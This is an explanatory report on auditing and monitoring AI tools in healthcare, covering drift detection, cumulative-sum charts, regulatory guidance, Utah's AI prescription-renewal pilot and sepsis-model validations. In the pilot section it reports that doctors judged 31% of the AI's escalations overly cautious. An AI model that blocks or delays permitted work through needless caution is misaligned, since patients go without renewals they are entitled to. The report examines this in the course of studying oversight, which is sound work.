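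In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on the AI tools that health insurers use to review care. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* reports that the AMA wants a new audit after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines, and a comprehensive audit at least once a year even if nothing has changed. The annual audit is useful because some changes, such as a gradual shift in who the patients are, happen without any single event that would trigger a review.

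The word "material" could weaken the first requirement, because a vendor that decides which changes are material may conclude that few are. It would be safer for the vendor to report every change and for the auditor to decide which ones need a review. The auditor can then look for unreported changes by checking the model and prompt versions in the log. An inventory kept for other purposes may not be precise enough. For example, UK regulations require hospitals to record the current version of software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans using ionising radiation, but only the year they installed it.

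### Watching the system between audits

Between audits, the chain can track figures that its software already produces. The simplest describe the incoming requests, such as patients' average age, the share of requests from each laboratory and the share with no eGFR. If the share with no eGFR jumps from 5% to 12% in a week, a connection to a laboratory has probably failed. The chain can investigate that day, before anyone has judged any renewals.

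How often doctors disagree with an AI system is another signal. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, an AI tool and radiologists disagree on 3% of possible collapsed lungs in one audit cycle and 8% in the next. The hospital might then review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it finds the cause. A fall in disagreement is harder to interpret. If doctors used to reject 8% of the system's recommendations and now reject 3%, the system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. To find out which, someone would have to review a random sample of the recommendations the doctors accepted.

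A third approach is to have other AI models repeat the system's work. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor that does this for tools that look for brain bleeds on CT scans. Five models with different designs, all trained for the same task, analyze every scan alongside the tool. The monitor reports how many of the five reach the same result as the tool. This doesn't require access to the tool's internals, which vendors seldom give. The table shows the results for a commercial tool on 2,919 scans.

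| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The tool was wrong about four times as often when at least one of the five models disagreed with it. But all five agreed with the tool on 138 of its 592 mistakes. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeds or something that looked like a bleed, so the models and the tool failed on the same difficult cases. An auditor who reviewed only scans where a model disagreed would miss nearly a quarter of the errors.

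The monitor also raises false alarms. Fang and colleagues flagged a reported bleed if at most two of the five models agreed with it, and a negative result only if none did. They then compared the rate of false alarms with the relative gain in the tool's accuracy that would result if radiologists corrected the flagged mistakes.

| Patients who have a bleed | Tool reports a bleed: gain | Tool reports a bleed: false alarms | Tool reports no bleed: gain | Tool reports no bleed: false alarms |
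|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

They concluded that flagging reported bleeds was worthwhile in all three settings, but that flagging negative results was worthwhile only when 30% of patients had a bleed. They gave equal weight to a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of false alarms. But a missed brain bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, so a hospital where 15% of patients have a bleed might reasonably keep both kinds of flag.

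In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training the five models for each new use requires labelled data for that use, which many hospitals can't easily produce. The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race. A clinic could still use a monitor like this to detect drift. If all five models usually agree with the system on 55% of cases and the figure falls to 45% in a month, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the system or the models are making more mistakes.

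None of these signals measures the error rate. To estimate it between audits, reviewers have to keep judging a small random sample, say 100 renewals a month, which takes about 33 hours and costs about $3,300.

### Detecting a rise with a cumulative-sum chart

With 100 cases a month, the monthly error rate jumps around too much to be of use. At a steady 2%, one month may have no errors and the next may have five. A *cumulative-sum chart* combines the evidence from successive cases. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the auditor starts at zero and updates the total after each case:

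- add 0.693 for an error
- subtract 0.021 for a sound renewal
- if the total falls below zero, set it back to zero
- raise an alarm when the total reaches a fixed height, such as 3

The two numbers measure how strongly each case favours an error rate of 4% over 2%. An error is twice as likely at 4%, so its number is the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. A sound renewal is slightly less likely at 4% (96% against 98%), so its number is the natural logarithm of 0.96/0.98, which is −0.021.

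It takes 33 or 34 sound renewals to cancel one error. When the error rate is 2%, there are about 49 sound renewals for each error, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 4% there are only 24, and the total climbs by about 0.8 for every 100 cases. A sudden cluster of errors can raise the alarm much sooner, since five errors in 27 cases are enough to take the total from zero to the alarm level of 3.

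The alarm height determines how often the chart raises a false alarm and how quickly it detects a real rise. The averages below are approximate and assume that the total is zero when the rate rises, that reviewers judge 100 cases a month, and that the system makes 1,600 renewals a month.

| Alarm height | Cases until a false alarm, at 2% | Cases until a true alarm, at 4% | Extra wrong renewals before the true alarm |
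|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 (10 months) | 170 (1.7 months) | 54 |
| 3 | 3,300 (nearly 3 years) | 290 (2.9 months) | 93 |
| 4 | 10,000 (about 8 years) | 410 (4.1 months) | 131 |

Each step up in height makes false alarms about three times rarer but delays a true alarm by about 120 cases. If an alarm only means that reviewers will read another 300 files, the chain can tolerate one false alarm a year and should choose a low height. If an alarm means suspending the system, a height of 3 or 4 makes more sense. The chain can also shorten the delay by paying for more reviews. At 300 cases a month and a height of 3, a true alarm takes about one month instead of three, but false alarms also come three times as often.

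The 2% has to be the rate that reviewers normally report, including the sound renewals they wrongly flag. If the true rate is 2% but reviewers report 4%, the chart will raise an alarm every few months about a system that hasn't changed. A new or stricter reviewer can also trigger an alarm, so the auditor should check for one before blaming the AI system.

### Why monthly tests cry wolf

Many organisations use a simpler method and test each month's sample for a rise in the error rate at the usual 5% level. If the error rate hasn't changed, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in twelve monthly tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A chain that tests ten clinics separately runs 120 tests a year and should expect about six false alarms. After a few false alarms, staff will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

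One remedy is to make each test stricter. If each of the twelve monthly tests has a 0.43% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is 5%. But to detect a rise from 2% to 4% as reliably as before, the auditor would need about 960 cases a month instead of 580.

*Sequential methods* let the auditor check the evidence after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm. One of them works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, doubles it after each error and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 after each sound renewal. If the true error rate is 2%, the bet is fair, because the average result of one round is

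0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

Someone who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however often they check the balance. An auditor who raises an alarm only when the balance reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided the cases are independent.

This is almost the same calculation as the chart. The logarithm of $20 is 3.0, so the auditor is using the chart with an alarm height of 3, but without resetting the total to zero. That difference matters when a fault appears late. After 1,000 cases at 2%, the total will be about −6.3. If the error rate then doubles, the total will take about 800 cases to return to zero. The chart avoids this delay by resetting, but it will raise a false alarm sooner or later. The bet is therefore better for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether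 a new version has an error rate above 2%, while the chart is better for watching a system that could go wrong at any time.

### What current guidance asks for

In banking, the closest equivalent of periodic review is model validation, in which a bank checks whether its models work as expected. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies in April 2026, sets no fixed interval. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a bank to sort its models into tiers by risk and to review the riskier ones more often or more thoroughly.

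| Guidance | Systems covered | How often to review | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists, March 2026 | AI for medical imaging | Each department decides, in proportion to clinical risk | Professional guidance |
| AMA, June 2026 | Clinical review tools used by insurers | After significant changes, and at least yearly | A policy the AMA will lobby for |
| Federal Reserve and two other agencies, April 2026 | Banks' statistical models and some AI | The bank decides, according to the model and its use | Not enforceable |
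| PRA, in effect since May 2024 | All models that inform business decisions, at banks with approved internal models | Depends on the model's risk tier | Supervisory expectation |

The US banking guidance excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. It covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads their applications and recommends a refusal. A footnote leaves the controls for such systems to the bank's own governance. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

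The agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The UK principles apply regardless of technology and include models bought from vendors. The PRA (2025) discussed with 21 firms in October 2025 how to apply them to AI and machine learning. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the Chancellor that most participants in a separate set of roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed rules on AI. Companies are seldom the first to ask for rules they would have to follow, though these participants may well be right that existing principles are enough. The principles are also less strict than they may look, since meeting them is not a condition for getting an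 internal model approved, as the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies.

Only the AMA sets a maximum interval. The others have good reason not to, because an interval suited to a tool that reads emergency scans would be wasteful for one that rarely changes and does little harm. But an organisation that sets its own interval can choose a convenient one. A regulator could set a maximum of one year and require organisations to publish the figures behind their chosen interval, including the number of faulty recommendations that could accumulate between audits.

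### Responding to a finding

Suppose the chart raises an alarm in October, and a full review traces the fault to an update on August 12. Since that update, the system has reversed the day and month on reports from one laboratory, so it sometimes treats an old kidney test as the latest. The sample contains only two wrong renewals from this laboratory, but one was for a patient whose latest eGFR was 27.

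The auditor should grade the finding by the worst harm the fault could do and how many people it could affect, as well as the number of errors in the sample. Because this finding is severe, the auditor should tell the chain's medical director that day, rather than wait for the written report, so that a doctor can call the patient.

The next step is to confirm the cause. The chain can rerun the stored requests with the dates corrected and check whether the system now passes them to a doctor. It should also ask why nobody caught the problem before the update went live, because the next update may introduce a different fault. The cause may also lie outside the AI system. In the mammography example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the hospital recalibrated the AI tool's threshold for the new imaging software instead of retraining the AI, which might have taken months, and the recall rate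 returned to an acceptable level.

The chain must protect patients while it looks for a permanent repair. If the laboratory accounts for 5% of renewals, the chain can send those 80 requests a month to doctors and leave the system running for everyone else. In the hypothetical case of the child's head scan, the hospital kept the tool for adults and put all children's head scans at the top of the list. A full suspension is necessary when nobody knows which recommendations are affected. The chain may also be able to go back to the version it used before August 12, if the vendor still offers it and it doesn't have a worse fault.

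### Looking back and telling people

The chain then has to find the other affected patients. The auditor's sample can't identify them, but a computer can search the whole log now that the cause is known. Suppose it finds 230 renewals since August 12 that relied on the laboratory's reports. The system chose the wrong test in 75 of them. In 62 of those, the right test would have led to the same recommendation. The other 13 patients should have been referred to a doctor, including 3 whose eGFR was below 30. Doctors should call those 3 the same day and the other 10 within a few days.

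The auditor should also check some renewals from before August 12, in case the fault is older than the update. If nobody knows when a fault began, the auditor can work backwards month by month until the errors disappear. That may mean re-examining years of decisions, as Michigan had to do with automated findings of unemployment fraud.

The 13 patients need to know what went wrong, what it could mean for their health and what to do next. The case for writing to the other 62 is weaker, because their recommendation would have been the same and an alarming letter might lead some of them to stop taking a drug they need. The chain should still include them in the figures it publishes. If the fault had caused wrong refusals, the organisation would have to reconsider each case and, where possible, restore what the person lost.

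The regulator and other users of the system need to know too, since clinics elsewhere may have installed the same update. The Royal College of Radiologists wants hospitals to report incidents, including events that almost caused an injury, to the UK medicines and devices regulator independently of the vendor. It also wants them to share audit findings with other hospitals, and it keeps a registry that shows which hospitals use the same tool. If each of 20 clinic chains finds two odd renewals and doesn't report them, nobody may realise that the chains have the same fault.

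### Checking the repair

A vendor can easily make the system give the right answer in the 13 cases that revealed the fault, so the auditor has to test the repair on cases the vendor has not seen. Showing that the error rate in the affected group is below 1% takes 299 cases with no errors, which would take almost four months to collect at 80 a month. The auditor can get an early answer by running older stored requests from the same laboratory through the repaired system, then confirm it on new ones. The auditor should also rerun some requests from other laboratories, because a change to the way the system reads one date format may break another.

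An improvement in the overall error rate is weak evidence that a repair worked. A test of the specific fault is stronger evidence because it is much harder to pass by luck. Suppose a system has a constant true error rate of 4%, but one sample shows 6%. If the chain then makes a repair that does nothing, the next sample will probably still show a rate below 6%, and the chain may attribute the difference to the repair. This mistake is especially likely when the chain makes repairs only after bad results.

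Once the repair has passed, the chain can bring the laboratory's patients back gradually, much as Utah reduces doctors' review of AI renewals in phases. Doctors might check every recommendation for the first few weeks, then a random share.

### Who can stop the system

Auditors can usually report a dangerous fault but can't switch the system off. The people who can are often the ones who benefit from leaving it on, because suspending it costs money and means admitting that something is wrong. The PRA recognises that staff who control model risk rely on their standing and authority to take steps such as restricting a model's use. It also expects banks to set performance thresholds in advance and to have procedures for limiting or prohibiting a model's use. The Federal Reserve guidance similarly calls for reviewers with enough standing and influence to bring about change.

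The clinic chain could give its medical director the power to suspend the system immediately, without asking the executives or the vendor. The contract should also state when suspension is automatic, such as when severe errors exceed their limit and nobody has found the cause within two days. A threshold does little to protect anyone unless crossing it has a prompt consequence. Under Meta's settlement, for example, the company could miss its targets for two periods in a row, which for housing ads meant eight months, before a dispute procedure could begin.

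Restarting a suspended system should be harder than suspending it. If the director who suspended the system can also restart it, executives may pressure that person to do so. The chain could instead require the auditor to confirm that the repair works. For severe faults, the health department should make the final decision on restarting, and it should also be able to order a suspension if the chain refuses. The vendor has a separate responsibility because it can withdraw a faulty version from all its customers at once.

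Fang and colleagues propose that policymakers require vendors to make monitoring possible before anyone uses their products. They also suggest that a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee monitoring as part of accrediting imaging facilities. Unlike an auditor hired by the hospital, an accrediting body would have some power over a hospital that ignored a bad result.

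Even a director with full authority will hesitate to stop a system if there is nothing to replace it. Handling 1,600 renewals a month at five minutes each takes about 133 hours of doctors' time. If the chain no longer has that capacity, suspending the system could leave patients without their medication, and the director may reasonably decide that a system with a 4% error rate is safer than no renewals. The chain should therefore keep enough doctors available to take over, and have them practise doing so for a day or two each year.

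## Reducing human review in steps: prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah and the health technology company Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system handles prescription renewal requests. At first, a doctor has to approve every renewal. If the results are good, doctors will check renewals only after they have gone out, and eventually check only a sample. This is a sensible way to introduce such a system, but the plan doesn't specify how good the results have to be. The pilot was still in its first phase in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

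### The agreement

Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a renewal, but its AI office can waive such rules for a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law also doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state is therefore the main check on the pilot.

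A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with the patient's record in Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor, which the agreement calls *escalation*. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes metformin.

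| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between doctors and the AI; successful transmission to pharmacies |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
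| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of performance and outcomes | Patient satisfaction; time from request to renewal |

The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them. If doctors agreed with the AI on 80% of renewals, Doctronic and a critic could disagree about whether the system was ready for phase two, and the agreement would give them no way to settle it. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but that phrase doesn't give a threshold either.

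Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with the acceptances and with the denials. The reports also include excerpts from a random sample of cases, with identifying details removed. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal. The state can demand more safeguards or end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the agreement sets no error rate at which the state would do either, or at which phase two would revert to phase one.

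Two news reports describe the phases differently from the signed text. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. In the signed text, the 250 are patients, across all drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two, but under the signed text doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the phases may have changed, but the signed text is the better guide unless the state publishes an amendment.

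The company has a financial reason to want less review. Becker's Hospital Review reports a temporary fee of $4 per renewal. If a doctor who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes on each renewal, the review costs $8.33, about twice the fee. Reviewing only 10% of renewals would cut the average cost to 83 cents per renewal. Patients have less to gain from the later phases, since they can already get renewals through the system in phase one. Later phases might make renewals faster and cheaper, which is a reason to move on once the evidence is good, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence.

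### What 250 clean cases could show

Suppose doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. By the zero-error formula, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 a year if the system went on to handle 100,000 renewals a year. After 1,250 reviews with no serious errors, the rate could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 a year at the same volume. If doctors checked only 10% of cases in phase two, as Fierce Healthcare reports, they would have reviewed 350 cases by the end of that phase instead of 1,250, and the upper bound would be about 0.85%.

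These bounds cover all the drugs together. If only 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, the serious-error rate for that group could still be as high as 26% after ten clean renewals. The version described in Becker's Hospital Review would be much more informative, because the drug list has nine classes and doctors would review 2,250 renewals before the AI acted alone in all of them. A plan like Utah's could also loosen review one class at a time. Allergy tablets could move to phase two after 250 clean cases, while blood thinners stayed in phase one until doctors had checked several times as many.

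People who try an AI prescription service in its first months could also be younger and healthier than those who use it once it is routine. The state's AI office acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among users.

The monthly sample in phase three has a different weakness because its size depends on the number of renewals. At 300 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 15 files. At 2,000 renewals with ten serious errors among them, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one error, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. A minimum number of files each month, with extra ones for riskier drugs, would be a better rule than a percentage.

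### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Reports on the results give percentages but no case counts, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pilot is still in phase one because it hasn't reached 250 patients or because the state isn't satisfied.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, the first or second doctor approved the renewal. When the AI escalated a case, doctors judged the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious 31%.

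The table applies these percentages to an invented 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What doctors decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Escalated (280) | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure adds the 43 to the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. It could not have been lower than 91%, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned and so could only raise the AI's approval rate. If the second doctor had also read the 655 and wanted more information for 33 of them, both doctors would have approved 622 of the 720, or 86%. State reviewers of food assistance made their error rates look better in much the same way.

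The fairer summary of how often a doctor agreed with the AI is 91%, but *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable account of the results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives only the 97%. The second review is still useful, because a doctor who asks for another blood test may simply be more cautious than most. The 22 renewals that both doctors questioned are more likely to be real mistakes than the other 43.

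*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, claims that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't support this claim if only disputed renewals got a second reading. In that case, two doctors would have read the same file in only 65 of the 720 cases and agreed on about a third of those. To compare the two kinds of agreement, two doctors would have to read the same random sample independently.

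The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they were checking renewals that the AI had already recommended. People tend to defer to the machine in such cases, though these doctors may still have judged well. Their review protects patients much better than no review would, but it is not an independent measurement, because the company was assessing its own system.

The seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring, although the company did the rating itself. An outside team that tried to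 make the system fail also found possible vulnerabilities, which the office considers unlikely to harm typical users.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it was overly cautious. In the state's data sheet, officials say that they welcome overcaution in a new system and aren't rushing to reduce it. They are right to wait, because in the invented example of 1,000 requests, the tuned system might approve another 87, including some that resemble the 193 requests that doctors wanted to see. It would also be a different system from the one doctors had checked, so the count of clean cases should start again.

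### Whether a doctor's agreement tests the standard of care

The doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to gather something important, the doctor would be missing it too and would probably agree with the AI.

Suppose a woman has taken metformin for years. In June, a hospital blood test puts her eGFR at 28, below the label's minimum for taking the drug. Nobody explains the result to her. In July she asks for a renewal. Surescripts shows she has filled her prescription on time, and she tells the AI she feels well and had a blood test last month. The AI recommends renewal, and a doctor reads the same answers and approves. The case counts towards the 91%, even though a doctor with her hospital record would have stopped the drug.

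The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which describes a full health record as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts record as a fill record. A fill record may lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital note that the drug was stopped. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

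But the office points out that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information too. Doctors approve queues of requests without reviewing each one closely, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorisation. A system that does as well as a hurried doctor may be good enough for many patients. The office admits the comparison is incomplete, though, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them.

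The memorandum recommends against requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free video appointment, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and some of them would lose access. It instead recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or have the appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

The drug list includes metformin, whose label calls for a kidney test at least once a year, and the memorandum itself names metformin as a drug for which kidney results matter. So one part of the office's case, that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, isn't quite true. The AI asks patients whether they have had their tests, but a patient can honestly say yes without knowing the result.

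For a better test, an auditor could take a random 300 renewals from patients who do share their records and give the full records to doctors who don't work for Doctronic and don't know what the AI recommended. If these doctors would have refused 12 of the 300 because of something the AI never saw, the AI was missing information that mattered in about 4% of those renewals. This result would be much better evidence about the standard of care than another 300 agreements between doctors and the AI, though it might not hold for patients who have no doctor and no record.

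### The objections and the state's answers

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

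The American College of Physicians (ACP) also wrote to the board's chair. It described a renewal request as a chance to notice a worsening condition or the need for a follow-up visit, and objected to any proposal to let an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The same objection applies to much ordinary practice, since a doctor who clears 50 requests in an hour isn't checking for worsening conditions either.

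State officials refused to suspend the pilot. They replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it. They also invited the board to review the data with them. This is a good defence of phase one, but the board mainly worried about an AI that renews prescriptions by itself, and the state can't answer that by pointing to a review that the plan later removes.

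The officials also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the members present on May 21, including two who had not signed the letter, ratified it unanimously. They also voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the board and the office have since set up a working group. The board's chair, Alan Smith, warned at the May meeting that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out.

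The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the stepwise design itself, because it makes human review occasional instead of continuous. Occasional review can be enough once there is good evidence that serious errors are rare, and nobody reviews every renewal a human doctor writes. The objection is stronger against moving to the next step after a set number of patients, regardless of what the reviews found.

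The criticism did lead to changes. The AI office's May memorandum proposed these conditions for riskier drugs:

- Remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Before renewing certain blood thinners and similar drugs, ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any patient who answers yes to a doctor. Require current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor.
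- Never let the AI renew a short course of steroids by itself.
- For the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a visit to a doctor at day 90.

Most of these are factual criteria that an auditor can easily check. The memorandum proposed nothing similar for metformin.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot.

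The state's slides list the changes as updated terms, better requirements for health records, a clearer process for certain drugs, the removal of one drug, and third-party validation of the reported data. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says the state dropped two drugs.

The third-party validation could be the most important of these changes. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had started an independent review, but gave no result. If the reviewers only confirm that Doctronic added up its doctors' verdicts correctly, they will be checking arithmetic, as Guidehouse did for Meta. To learn whether the renewals were sound, they would have to judge a random sample themselves, including renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved. The state should wait for that assessment before it allows phase two.

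### Keeping the pilot within its evidence

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law and policy at Stanford, warns of *scope creep*. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, a vendor may be able to change a system significantly after a customer has accepted it, without the scrutiny it received at the start. She also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. The company has malpractice insurance for the AI, but Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable. Mello is on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare, so officials have heard from at least one critic directly.

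Her concern about scope is realistic. Besides tuning the system to approve more renewals, Doctronic hopes to add drugs to the list, possibly including GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, says this will happen only after the system has proved safe and effective. But 1,250 error-free renewals of tablets would be little evidence that the system could safely renew an injected drug. The state could prevent scope creep by tying each phase to one version of the system and one list of drugs. A new drug would start in phase one, even if the rest of the list had reached phase three.

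Utah's newer pilots follow the same pattern with different numbers. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, and then reviews at least 10% a month. Even if the doctor finds no serious errors for those 500 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.6%. That risk is easier to accept for a cream that may irritate the skin than for a blood thinner.

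Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the company won't be judging its own system unsupervised. Another company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that August AI may serve only stable adults and must screen them for suicidal thoughts. According to HealthDay, the company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, so someone must decide that the evidence is good enough and sign off on it.

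## What audits of systems in use have found

Utah's renewal system is too new for anyone to know how it would do in a thorough outside review. Other automated systems ran for years before anyone checked their results properly. One, a hospital tool, missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases it was supposed to predict. Another led a state to falsely accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Independent checks can find faults that operators missed. But New York City's law requiring yearly audits has produced few public ones, and there is little evidence on how much audits improve the systems they examine.

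### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). In most of the 843 stays, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis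 who did not, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

The study also measured how well the model ranked patients, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

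Most of that gap came from the choice of criteria. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

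In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model. It addressed some of the earlier criticisms, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that it did better than the old version at all four.

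| Health system | AUC, old version to new | Score at which the new version catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Range for all four: 0.65–0.84 to 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | to 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | to 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | to 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

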